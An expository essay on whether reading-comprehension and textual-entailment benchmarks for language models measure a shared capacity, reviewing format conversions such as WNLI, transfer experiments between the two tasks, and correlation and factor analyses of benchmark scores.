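The Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test of pronouns, shows more directly how much the format can matter. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two, and is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis included this example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The other sentence in the pair replaces "feared" with "advocated".

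The program has to decide who "they" are. The answer is the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Posed this way, the item is a comprehension question with two options.

Wang and colleagues converted such items into an entailment task for GLUE, called WNLI, by replacing the pronoun with each candidate. The councilmen sentence with "feared" becomes the premise, and *The demonstrators feared violence* becomes a hypothesis that it does not entail. The best models of the time did poorly on WNLI. According to the timeline in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), systems based on BERT did no better in 2018 than always answering "not entailed", which is correct for 65% of the test items.

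Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020) report in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* that WNLI items are much easier to approach when turned back into a choice of referent. All the approaches to WNLI that they describe did this. The first model to beat the 65% baseline scored 74.7%, RoBERTa reached 89.0% in June 2019, and T5 later reached 94.5%.

The models' training changed along with the format. The model that scored 74.7% was a version of BERT trained further on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, in which it had to restore a hidden repeated noun, and on a separate set of pronoun problems. RoBERTa and T5 also had more extensive general training than BERT.

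Wang and colleagues note that some hypotheses appear in both the training set and the development set, which developers use to check progress, but with opposite labels. This can easily happen with paired sentences, because a small change to the premise can make a false hypothesis, such as *The demonstrators feared violence*, true. A model that memorised hypotheses with their labels would do worse than chance on these items, so the entailment version may have looked harder than it was. Wang and colleagues also warn that a WNLI score does not correspond systematically to a score on the original task, because WNLI presents each candidate separately.

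Isolating the effect of the format requires keeping the model the same. *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) does this with BERT and RoBERTa, using items from SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE. Each item marks a pronoun and one noun phrase, and the model has to predict whether the pronoun refers to that phrase. For example, in *Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset*, the model might have to predict whether "he" refers to "Jim".

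The researchers compared six ways of posing this task, changing the setup step by step. They trained the model 60 times for each. In the multiple-choice versions, a separate program found the other noun phrases in the sentence, and the model answered "yes" only if the marked phrase scored higher than all of them. This change alone improved performance by 2 to 6 points.

The gain comes from extra information, as it did in the first version of QNLI. A model given both "Jim" and "Kevin" can rely on exactly one of them being correct. Liu and colleagues write that supplying the candidates brings gains "without significantly changing the reasoning ability of the model".

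Choosing between candidates accounts for only part of the improvement on this test. Accuracy on the validation items rose by 21.1% for RoBERTa and 10.5% for BERT from the original yes-or-no setup to the most successful one. That setup also reused the part of the model that had learned to fill in hidden words, which made the task much like the one used in the model's general training. A poor score on a converted item can therefore result from a format unlike the model's training tasks.

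The benefit of multiple choice may not be general. Liu and colleagues saw no gain from it on WinoGrande, a larger collection of similar problems. They also found that a single setup could score anywhere from random guessing to the best published results, depending on training settings and random choices. Any comparison based on one training run per format, including the one on RACE, therefore calls for caution.

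### One question in four formats

A larger experiment allows a comparison item by item. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*) had language models rewrite multiple-choice questions from six exam collections in three other formats. The true-or-false version states one of the options as a fact, much like an entailment hypothesis. The gap-filling version leaves out the answer, and the open version asks for it without showing options. After several rounds of checking, 11,842 questions remained, each with three wordings in every format. A model counted as solving a question in a given format if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly.

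GLM4-9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters, solved 62.6% of the test questions as true-or-false items, 47.7% as multiple choice, 26.6% as open questions and 24.8% as gap-filling. It solved 76.7% in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four.

The model solved all four versions of 12.1% of the questions. If success in one format were unrelated to success in the others, it would solve all four versions of only 0.626 × 0.477 × 0.266 × 0.248 = 2.0%. The most it could solve in all four is 24.8%, its score on the hardest format. The actual figure is six times what independence would give and about half of the maximum, so success in one format is clearly related to success in the others but far from guarantees it.

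The 76.7% solved in at least one format is harder to interpret, because it includes lucky guesses. A model that knew nothing could solve half of the true-or-false items by guessing. A model can also reject a false statement without knowing the right answer, just as someone may know that Sydney is not the capital of Australia but be unable to name the capital. Liu and colleagues measure consistency by dividing the share solved in all formats by the share solved in at least one, which gives 15.8% for GLM4-9B. That figure probably understates how consistent the model is on questions whose answers it knows.

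A better measure is how often the model also succeeds in the other three formats when it has solved a question as a gap-filling item, where guessing rarely helps. Dividing GLM4-9B's score for all four formats (12.1) by its gap-filling score (24.8) gives 49%. The table shows how further training changed this figure.

| Further training of GLM4-9B | Solved in at least one format (%) | Solved in all four (%) | Solved as gap-filling (%) | Share of gap-filling successes solved in all four (%) |
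|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 49 |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6 | 12.1 | 22.6 | 53 |
| 30% of questions in all four formats, the rest as multiple choice | 90.4 | 17.0 | 28.0 | 61 |
| All questions in all four formats | 92.2 | 19.6 | 32.5 | 60 |

The second and third rows used the same number of training examples. More multiple-choice training raised the multiple-choice score from 47.7% to 53.2% but did not increase the share of questions solved in all four formats, while training on a mix of formats did. Part of a model's inconsistency therefore comes from too little training on a format rather than from missing knowledge.

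Larger models also do better. GLM4-32B, from the same family, solved 26.0% of the questions in all four formats before any further training, more than the smaller model solved after training. For Llama-3.1, the figure was 6.7% with 8 billion parameters and 15.3% with 70 billion. These are small or medium-sized models, so their inconsistency is probably not typical of the strongest models of 2026.

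Some of the inconsistency comes from the questions. When people checked a sample of the rewritten versions, they judged on average that 91.7% preserved the original answer and 90.7% could be understood on their own. If a rewrite changes the answer, a model that answers both versions correctly will look inconsistent.

The evidence is indirect for reading comprehension, because these questions test knowledge and come without a passage. A model can fail the open version because it can't recall a fact it would recognise among the options. In a comprehension test the fact is in the passage, so recall should matter less and verdicts should match more often. But a long passage also gives a model more ways to go wrong. An experiment with the same four formats and a passage for every question would show which effect is larger.

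### Models that reject their own answers

A model can also produce an answer and then reject it when asked whether it is correct. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) calls agreement between the two steps generator-validator consistency. In the paper's opening example, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether "7 + 8 = 15" was true or false. Across the paper's tasks, which included arithmetic and factual questions, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time.

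Producing an answer resembles a comprehension test with free answers, and checking it resembles an entailment judgement, so this closely parallels the matching verdicts we would expect if the two tests drew on a shared capacity. But a model that rejects its own answer is not always contradicting itself, since the cautious model above would do so without changing its estimates. The arithmetic example is different because there is no uncertainty about the sum.

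Li and colleagues removed much of the inconsistency by training a model on its own answers and verdicts, keeping only those that agreed. Alpaca-30B's consistency rose from 60% to 93%. The method needs no answer key, so it could in principle also teach a model to judge its own wrong answers to be correct. In their tests, however, both the answers and the verdicts became more accurate on average.

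## Does training on one task help with the other?

If comprehension and entailment draw on the same capacity, training a model on one should improve its score on the other. But a gain alone is weak evidence of a shared capacity, because almost any extra training can help a model that has seen few examples. A fair test compares the gain with that from the same amount of training on an unrelated task, such as judging whether film reviews are positive. If, for example, 100,000 entailment pairs raise a comprehension score by six points and 100,000 film reviews raise it by four, at most two of the six points come from something specific to entailment.

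Those two points could still come from something other than shared understanding. Entailment and comprehension items both consist of two texts, while a film review is only one, so the model may just have got used to the layout. The two datasets may also share vocabulary, for example if both come from Wikipedia. Researchers ran the main experiments between 2006 and 2021, on models much weaker than today's. They mostly wanted better scores, so few included all the controls this question needs.

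### Yes-or-no questions

In *BoolQ*, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) came closest to the fair comparison. Their dataset has 16,000 yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, such as *Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?*, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. They trained a small neural network first on another dataset, then on 9,400 BoolQ questions, and tested it on new ones. Always answering "yes" would score 62.2%.

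| First training on | Task | Examples | BoolQ accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 69.6 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 392,000 | 75.6 |
| SNLI | Entailment | 351,000 | 73.2 |
| Quora Question Pairs | Judging whether two questions mean the same | 364,000 | 71.3 |
| Natural Questions | Finding the paragraph that answers a question | 93,000 | 72.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Telling right answers from wrong ones | 130,000 | 69.8 |
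| RACE | Multiple-choice comprehension | 549,000 | 68.4 |

The Quora data is the best control because it has almost as many examples as MultiNLI and also consists of pairs of texts. It added only 1.7 points, compared with 6.0 for MultiNLI, so the amount of data and the two-text layout explain little of MultiNLI's advantage. Clark and colleagues also point out that RACE and SQuAD 2.0 are more like BoolQ than MultiNLI is, since they have questions and longer passages, but neither helped much.

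Training on RACE didn't help, but this is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems. The network answered only 42.3% of RACE's own four-option questions correctly, so it had little comprehension ability to transfer.

MultiNLI seems to have helped mainly through its contradictions. BoolQ's passages and questions rarely contain negation, so a reader usually has to infer a "no" from a fact that rules out a "yes". For example, one passage reports that the San Jose Sharks reached the Stanley Cup finals once and lost, which implies that they have not won the Cup. Removing the contradiction pairs from MultiNLI lowered accuracy to 72.9%, while removing the neutral pairs, which left the same number of examples, lowered it only to 74.8%. Training on MultiNLI also raised BERT's accuracy on the test questions from 76.7% to 80.4%, and most of that improvement disappeared without the contradictions.

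This is good evidence that entailment training teaches something needed to answer yes-or-no questions, although these are the comprehension questions most like entailment items. The networks also did no better than always answering "yes" until they had trained on BoolQ itself, so the entailment data made the task easier to learn but wasn't enough on its own.

### Comparisons across many tasks

Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, tested 110 pairings of a first task with a target task, training RoBERTa three times on each pairing. The table gives the change in points on one entailment test (RTE) and two comprehension tests.

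| First training on | Examples | RTE | BoolQ | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (entailment) | 392,702 | +3.1 | +1.4 | +6.5 |
| SciTail (entailment) | 23,596 | +3.4 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| Cosmos QA (comprehension) | 25,588 | +5.1 | +1.1 | +10.1 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 67,349 | +2.6 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| SocialIQA (questions about social situations) | 33,410 | −4.3 | −2.8 | −10.6 |
| Quora Question Pairs | 363,846 | −2.4 | −4.2 | −4.2 |

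Training on film reviews, an unrelated task, raised the entailment score by 2.6 points, which shows why a control is necessary. Training on Cosmos QA raised it 2.5 points more than the reviews did, with less than half as many examples. This is consistent with a shared capacity, but the difference is only about seven of RTE's 278 items. In the other direction, training on MultiNLI gave a BoolQ score only half a point higher than training on the reviews. The difference on MultiRC was more convincing, at 5.4 points, although MultiNLI is almost six times as large as the review dataset. Training on MultiNLI slightly lowered scores on two other comprehension tests, Cosmos QA and ReCoRD.

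SciTail, an entailment dataset, and Cosmos QA, a comprehension dataset, are nearly equal in size. Training on Cosmos QA helped with RTE at least as much as training on SciTail did, which would be surprising if the two tasks required unrelated abilities.

The large losses after training on SocialIQA and the Quora data probably reflect damage to the model rather than a conflict between tasks. After training on the Quora data, RoBERTa could hardly learn to label parts of speech, and its score fell from 98.1 to 0.7. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest that a model can forget what it learned in general training, and also report runs that never got beyond chance. MultiNLI's large lead over the Quora data here means little, because a first task that ruins the model is not a fair control. In the BoolQ experiment, by contrast, the Quora data improved the network's score.

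*Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (Vu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) covered 33 datasets with a smaller model, BERT. Training first on QNLI, the 105,000 pairs made from SQuAD questions, raised the score on RTE from 60.6% to 70.4%. The Quora data, with more than three times as many examples, raised it only to 61.7%, and film reviews lowered it to 56.0%. The reworked comprehension questions therefore helped with entailment for reasons beyond the amount of data and the two-text layout. MultiNLI, another entailment dataset, helped more, raising the score to 77.6%.

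Vu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 1,000 examples of every task to control for dataset size, and QNLI's advantage disappeared. The score on RTE was 54.7% without training on another task first, 55.7% after QNLI, 55.5% after MultiNLI and 55.9% after film reviews. But 1,000 examples were too few for BERT to learn entailment. It labelled only 38.7% of MultiNLI pairs correctly after that training, compared with 33% for guessing, so it had almost nothing to transfer. A useful comparison needs datasets that are equal in size and large enough to learn from.

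The same small-data experiment suggests how much the form of a task's output can matter. For each question-answering dataset, Vu and colleagues took the best first task of each type. The best word-labelling tasks, such as marking parts of speech, improved scores by an average of 30% relative to the starting scores. The best classification tasks, a group that includes entailment, improved them by 7.3%. Practice with the form of output could explain the difference, because BERT made a decision about every word when it labelled parts of speech or marked an answer in a passage, but only one decision per item when it classified a pair of texts. The result therefore doesn't show that comprehension has more in common with grammar exercises than with entailment.

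### Short premises and long passages

Most large entailment datasets have premises of a sentence or two, so a model trained on them has had no practice in combining information from across a passage. Trivedi and colleagues designed a system called Multee to get around this. It uses an entailment model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI in two places:

1. The model compares each sentence of the text with the answer sentence, and the system uses the result to score how relevant that sentence is.
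2. The model compares the sentences with the answer sentence again, and the system merges these comparisons partway through the model's processing, giving more weight to the relevant sentences. The verdict is therefore about the text as a whole.

On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions for which a search program supplies the facts, Multee was 55.8% accurate with entailment training and 42.2% without it. On MultiRC, whose questions require several sentences of a passage, the same training raised Multee's F1 score only from 68.3 to 69.9. A simpler system that joined all the sentences into one premise gained 15.6 points on MultiRC from the same entailment data. The size of a gain therefore depends both on what the tasks share and on what the system could already learn without entailment training. Trivedi and colleagues did not compare entailment with an unrelated first task, so some of the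 improvement may come from extra training of any kind.

In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Question Answering and Text Summarization*, Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2021) argue that premise length is the main reason entailment models do poorly on comprehension. To test this, they converted RACE into entailment items with long premises and trained RoBERTa on them. They compared this model with copies trained on MultiNLI and on ANLI, an entailment dataset with items written to fool existing models. They tested all the models on three comprehension datasets, also converted to entailment, that none of them had been trained on.

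| Training data | Average premise (words) | MultiRC (%) | DREAM (%) | Cosmos QA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| MultiNLI | 22 | 60.6 | 67.8 | 38.1 |
| ANLI | 54 | 68.0 | 74.1 | 49.7 |
| Converted RACE | 271 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 73.6 |

Mishra and colleagues checked two other explanations for RACE's advantage. Vocabulary can't explain it, because MultiNLI shares about as much vocabulary with the test datasets as RACE does. The RACE model also didn't depend on quirks of the automatic conversion. When people converted small samples of the questions by hand, it scored about 3 points higher on MultiRC, 4 on DREAM and 22 on Cosmos QA.

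However, RACE differs from MultiNLI and ANLI in more than length. It consists of comprehension questions, many of which require inferences about feelings or everyday knowledge. The kind of inference in the training data seems to matter at least as much as length. RACE's lead over ANLI is about 9 points on MultiRC, where passages average 252 words, and 24 on Cosmos QA, where they average only 75, not many more than in ANLI. If length were the main obstacle, the lead should be largest on MultiRC.

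A test on news summaries isolates the effect of length better, because the training data stays the same. The MultiNLI model judged whether articles supported sentences from their summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 51.9% on whole articles, barely better than guessing. When the researchers split the articles into segments and kept the highest score, it rose to 69.9%. But on DREAM, a dataset of questions about conversations, splitting the text lowered the same model's accuracy from 67.8% to 42.3%, probably because many answers depend on more than one speaker's turn.

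The model trained on RACE scored 86.6% on the summary sentences when given the articles whole. Training on comprehension questions had prepared it for a task very close to ordinary entailment much better than training on MultiNLI did.

A more direct remedy is to build entailment datasets with longer texts. *DocNLI* (Yin, Radev and Xiong, 2021) assembled 942,000 training pairs from ANLI, news summaries and converted SQuAD questions. Premises run to several hundred words, and some hypotheses are whole summaries. To produce hypotheses that the article does not entail, the researchers changed words, names or sentences in accurate summaries.

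They then tested RoBERTa on MCTest, a set of four-option questions about short fictional stories, without training it on any of them. On the larger part of MCTest, the model chose the right option 70.7% of the time after training on MultiNLI, 78.7% after ANLI and 85.8% after DocNLI. The DocNLI score is the hardest to interpret, because that dataset contains converted comprehension questions and is more than twice the size of MultiNLI. The other two scores are better evidence of transfer. They show that a model trained further only on entailment could answer most of the questions once they were rewritten as statements, compared with 25% for guessing.

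### Entailment models as answer checkers

An entailment model can also help with comprehension by checking the answers of a separate question-answering system. Harabagiu and Hickl (2006), in *Methods for Using Textual Entailment in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tested this on 500 factual questions from earlier contests. Their system searched a large document collection and ranked the possible answers. On questions whose expected answer type it could identify, it was right 32.0% of the time. Removing answers that failed an entailment check and re-ranking the rest raised this to 44.1%. Using entailment earlier, to choose which passages to search for answers, raised it to 52.4%.

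For example, one question was what Peter Minuit bought for the equivalent of $24. The original system's top-ranked passage was about a man who "walked away with the whole island." The entailment check removed that passage and moved one that names Manhattan from sixth place to first.

These gains are large, but they don't isolate the effect of learning entailment. Harabagiu and Hickl had also trained the checker on 5,000 question-answer pairs. Half of those pairs contained wrong answers from the same question-answering system, so the checker was trained partly to spot that system's mistakes.

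Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test in 2021 with an entailment model trained only on MultiNLI. They combined each question and answer into a statement, and the model checked whether a sentence from the passage supported it. On SQuAD 2.0, the model accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable questions and rejected 78.5% of the answers that a question-answering system proposed for unanswerable ones.

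An entailment checker can also help a system decide when to answer. Across five datasets, Chen and colleagues had a system answer only the 20% of questions it was most confident about. Combining the system's confidence with the checker's score raised F1 on the answered questions from 81.6 to 87.1. This checker was trained on both MultiNLI and converted items from Natural Questions. A checker trained on MultiNLI alone was, on average, worse than the system's own confidence for choosing which questions to answer.

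Chen and colleagues found that training on the converted questions plus MultiNLI worked slightly better than training on the converted questions alone, and they conclude that the two kinds of data are compatible. But the mixture was twice as large, so the extra examples may have helped regardless of their content.

Transfer might be limited even if both tasks require the same reading, because the premise doesn't entail every correct answer. In the sample of 300 disagreements, the checker had rejected 220 correct answers, 98 of them because the premise lacked necessary information. One premise mentioned Roxette, the correct answer to a question about the song "It Must Have Been Love", but not the song itself, which came up later in the passage.

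Training on such questions rewards a model for answering "Roxette", while entailment training rewards it for accepting a claim only when the text supports it. The two kinds of training can therefore teach a model to respond to the same text in opposite ways, even when it understands the text equally well in both cases.

### Models that have already practised both

The benefit of entailment training has shrunk as models have improved. On BoolQ's development questions, training on MultiNLI raised the score of Clark and colleagues' small network by 5.9 points and BERT's by 4.1. Pruksachatkun and colleagues found a gain of only 1.4 points for RoBERTa, probably because better general training had already taught it much of what MultiNLI could teach.

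The experiment is even harder to run on current language models. It requires a model trained on one task but not the other, and developers now train models to follow instructions for a wide range of tasks, typically including both. The ten-task program from 2018 had the same problem on a smaller scale, because it had already been trained on MultiNLI when it scored well on SNLI. If extra entailment training doesn't improve a current model's comprehension, the tasks may be unrelated, or the model may already have learned what they share. The 2026 experiment, in which training on four formats made answers more consistent, doesn't settle whether training on one task helps with the other either, because each question appeared in every format.

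A cleaner test would start with a model whose training data contained neither task, then train one copy on comprehension, one on entailment and one on something unrelated, in equal amounts. Removing the well-known datasets would be easy, but other examples would remain. Textbooks and exam guides are full of passages followed by questions, some of which ask whether a statement is true, so ordinary web text would probably train a model on both tasks before the experiment began.

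## Do models that do well on one test do well on the other?

If comprehension and entailment tests measure the same ability, models that score high on one should also score high on the other. These scores are easier to collect than results on matched items, but harder to interpret, because strong models tend to do well on nearly every test.

Psychologists have the same trouble with traits such as courage, which they can only infer from questionnaires and other people's reports. They require a test to have convergent validity, meaning that it correlates strongly with other tests of the same trait, and discriminant validity, meaning that it correlates less strongly with tests of other traits. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies both requirements to language models. If scores on one mathematics test correlate no more strongly with scores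 on another mathematics test than with scores on a history quiz, they are no evidence of a mathematical ability separate from general ability.

### Why one correlation is not enough

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers check both requirements in a single table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* explains that they thought every score depended on both the trait and the way it was measured. To separate the two influences, researchers have to measure several traits in several ways. *Examining Quadratic Relationships Between Traits and Methods in Two Multitrait-Multimethod Models* describes a study in which children, parents, teachers and peers all rated the children's depression and competence. If a teacher's depression ratings are more closely related to the same teacher's competence ratings than to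 the parents' depression ratings, the scores reflect the teacher more than the child.

For reading tests, the trait is the capacity and the way of measuring it is the format. Suppose researchers test the same models on reading and on arithmetic, and pose each both as questions with options and as statements to judge. They might get these (invented) correlations:

| | Reading, options | Reading, statements | Arithmetic, options |
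|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, statements | 0.80 | | |
| Arithmetic, options | 0.55 | 0.40 | |
| Arithmetic, statements | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The two reading tests correlate at 0.80 although their formats differ. Reading and arithmetic tests correlate at 0.55 when they share a format and at 0.40 when they don't, so format matters a little, but less than capacity. If tests that share only a format correlated at 0.80 and tests that share only a capacity correlated at 0.55, the scores would mostly reflect how well a model handles options or statements. If all six correlations were 0.80, the four tests might measure only how good a model is overall. The two reading tests would still correlate at 0.80 in that case, so we can't tell from their correlation alone whether they share a reading capacity or reflect general strength.

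### Belebele and XNLI

*The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct comparison of comprehension and entailment scores. Belebele, the comprehension test, has 900 four-option questions about short passages, which professional translators put into 122 language variants. XNLI, the entailment test, is a version of MultiNLI in 15 languages. Across those 15 languages and three multilingual models, scores on the two tests correlate at 0.85, with Belebele scores about 10 points lower.

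The high correlation of 0.85 mostly reflects differences between languages, because models that do badly in a language on one test also do badly in it on the other. The three models perform similarly, with averages between 58.9% and 60.2% over all 122 variants of Belebele, but each scored around 80% in English. Bandarkar and colleagues name the amount of training text in a language as one of the two main influences on performance in it. A model trained on little Swahili text will do badly on both reading questions and entailment hypotheses in Swahili, and presumably on arithmetic problems in Swahili too.

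A partial correlation, which removes the influence of a third quantity, shows how much this could matter. Suppose the amount of training text in a language correlates at 0.85 with each of the two scores. Removing its influence lowers the correlation between the scores from 0.85 to (0.85 − 0.85²)/(1 − 0.85²), or about 0.46. If training text correlates at 0.92 with each score, almost no correlation is left. The real figures for training text could be lower, which would leave more of the correlation between the scores. A third test in the same 15 languages, on something other than reading, would help show how much of the correlation is due to training text, but the comparison doesn't include one.

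The 10-point difference is a separate matter from correlation, because two tests can correlate perfectly even if one is always harder. The different scores for guessing, 25% on Belebele and 33% on XNLI, explain little of the difference. A model with 80% on XNLI has covered 70% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, and one with 70% on Belebele has covered 60%, so the difference is still 10 points. Training is a more likely cause. Models can be trained for XNLI on a large set of very similar items, whereas Belebele has no training set, and Bandarkar and colleagues had to assemble one from other multiple-choice datasets.

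People seem to find Belebele easier than MultiNLI. Four of Belebele's makers each answered about 30 of its English questions and averaged 97.6%, while *Human vs. Muppet* estimates human accuracy on MultiNLI at 92.8%. The first figure is uncertain by several points because it is based on so few questions, and doubtful labels may lower the second. Still, if both tests required the same kind of reading at different levels of difficulty, we would expect people and models to find the same test harder.

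Bandarkar and colleagues considered using entailment items in Belebele, their reading comprehension test, but rejected them because a model can more easily answer such items from what it already knows. One Belebele passage says that most insects can fold back their wings, which lets them hide in more small places. The question is what this ability increases, and the options are food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates and flight speed. The passage also mentions food, mates and flying, so a reader has to connect the folding with the hiding. A reader who saw only the statement *Folding back its wings increases an insect's flight speed* might reject it from general knowledge about wings. If this is common, entailment scores partly measure knowledge that Belebele scores don't, and the correlation between them should be lower than for two pure reading tests. But if both scores depend on knowledge,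 that raises the correlation.

### What other tests correlate at

Whether 0.85 is impressive depends on how strongly unrelated tests correlate. Factor analysis starts from these correlations and looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for them. In its simplest form,

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of a model's scores, f is its level on each factor, and e is whatever the factors leave unexplained. L contains the loadings, which state how much each score depends on each factor. A loading near 1 means that the score follows the factor closely, and a loading near 0 means that it hardly depends on it.

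*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied this to 29 language models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Correlations were generally higher between tasks that a cognitive scientist on the team had marked as requiring the same ability. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores, and the researchers named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The table shows the loadings of six tasks.

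| Task | Type | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | Questions about stories and scripts | 0.86 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| IMDB | Judging film reviews | 0.84 | −0.02 | −0.33 |
| WikiFact | Factual knowledge | 0.82 | −0.08 | 0.26 |
| LegalSupport | Legal reasoning | 0.47 | −0.16 | 0.48 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical reasoning | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

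The 27 tasks include several comprehension tests but none of the standard entailment datasets, such as SNLI, MultiNLI or RTE, so the analysis can't show where entailment belongs. BoolQ, whose questions are the most like entailment items, falls under comprehension with NarrativeQA, which slightly supports the idea that comprehension and entailment draw on a shared capacity.

But "comprehension" may be too specific a name for this factor. Judging film reviews loads on it as heavily as answering questions about whole stories, and so does a test of factual knowledge. Of the three factors, it also correlates most strongly with the logarithm of model size (0.70, compared with 0.49 for language modelling and 0.51 for reasoning). The factors also correlate with one another (0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling). The analysis fits the data poorly by the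 usual standards. Burnell and colleagues attribute this to the small number of models, and a second method, better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups of tasks.

Kearns argues that factors like this one largely measure model size. Across 4,395 models tested on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained, and model size predicted nearly half of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

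Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tests but leaves much of it unexplained. Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor illusory, because it split into three smaller ones when the analysis took model size into account and let scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. However, an analysis with the curve but without model size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split seems to have come mostly from the curve. The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence of the influence of size.

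Kearns also describes an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac (2024), in which the average correlation was 0.73. Ilić and Gignac had hoped to separate reading and writing from specialised knowledge, as psychologists do for people, but found no acceptable statistical model that did so.

Scores on dissimilar tests typically correlate at between 0.56 and 0.73 across language models. A correlation of 0.85 between comprehension and entailment would be high by comparison if it also came from comparing many models in one language. Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list correlate at 0.93, which suggests how high the correlation can be when two tests measure nearly the same skill. Shortcuts shared by two datasets could also raise their correlation.

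### One ability for every test

Exam boards often use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, applied it to 18 language models and 29 datasets, including five entailment datasets and many comprehension tests. The probability that a model answers an item correctly is

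p = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the item's difficulty. The discrimination α states how sharply the item separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it, and γ is the chance that a very weak model gets the item right anyway. For an item with three labels and γ = 1/3, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a probability of 1/3 + (2/3)/2, or two thirds.

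The analysis gives each model a single ability score, θ, for all 29 datasets, so the same score applies when a model labels SNLI pairs and when it marks answers in SQuAD 2.0 passages. Because the analysis assumes that the two tasks share a capacity, its results can't be evidence that they do. Vania and colleagues suggest that later work could give each model several ability scores, which might show which datasets test similar abilities.

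A model's score on entailment or reading comprehension can depend heavily on the dataset. RoBERTa labelled 92.7% of SNLI pairs correctly but only 50.8% of ANLI pairs, although both are entailment tests with three labels. Among multiple-choice comprehension tests, it scored 92.8% on MCScript and 73.3% on QuAIL. It therefore appears better at entailment when SNLI is compared with QuAIL, but better at comprehension when ANLI is compared with MCScript.

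Span-extraction datasets such as SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA separated strong models from weak ones best. Vania and colleagues warn that this does not show that such items test understanding better. A model that marks a span chooses from far more possible answers than one that picks a label, so weak models are less likely to guess correctly.

The same scores could fill a table like Campbell and Fiske's. The 29 datasets include plausible controls, such as WiC, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. But 12 of the 18 models are small variants of RoBERTa whose general training used between a million and a billion words. Correlations across these models would mostly reflect the amount of training, much as the correlation between Belebele and XNLI may reflect the amount of text in each language.

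### A model with an uneven profile

A single model can also do very well on one test and badly on the other. *GLoRE* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of 12 logical reasoning datasets that includes both kinds of test, and it was later updated with results for models released up to early 2025. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored 92.35% on AR-LSAT, a set of five-option questions from the American law school admission test, but 61.53% on the entailment dataset HELP. The gap is larger after adjusting for guessing, because the model covered 90% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on AR-LSAT and only 42% on HELP.

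The entailment format can't be the main cause, because QwQ-32B scored 81.96% on TaxiNLI, which has the same three labels. The content of HELP is a more likely cause. HELP tests monotonicity, which concerns whether a sentence still holds when part of it is replaced by a more specific or more general phrase. *Every passenger missed the train* entails *Every passenger with luggage missed the train*. But *Some passenger missed the train* does not entail *Some passenger with luggage missed the train*, since the passenger who missed it may have had no luggage. A model could do well on AR-LSAT, whose long puzzles require combining several rules, and still make mistakes about the effect of "every" and "some".

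Wrong or debatable labels in HELP are another possible cause. The three reasoning models in the table below differ by 16 points on LogiQA 2.0, the multiple-choice version of the Chinese civil service questions, but by only about two points on HELP. Their HELP scores could be this close because all three have reached the limit that the labels allow, or because they share a weakness. People would have to relabel a sample of HELP to find out which.

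| Model | LogiQA 2.0 (comprehension, %) | TaxiNLI (entailment, %) | HELP (entailment, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 23.2 | 44.7 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4 | 72.3 | 60.1 | 46.0 |
| o1 mini | 69.4 | 81.4 | 63.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.2 | 75.7 | 62.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7 | 82.0 | 61.5 |

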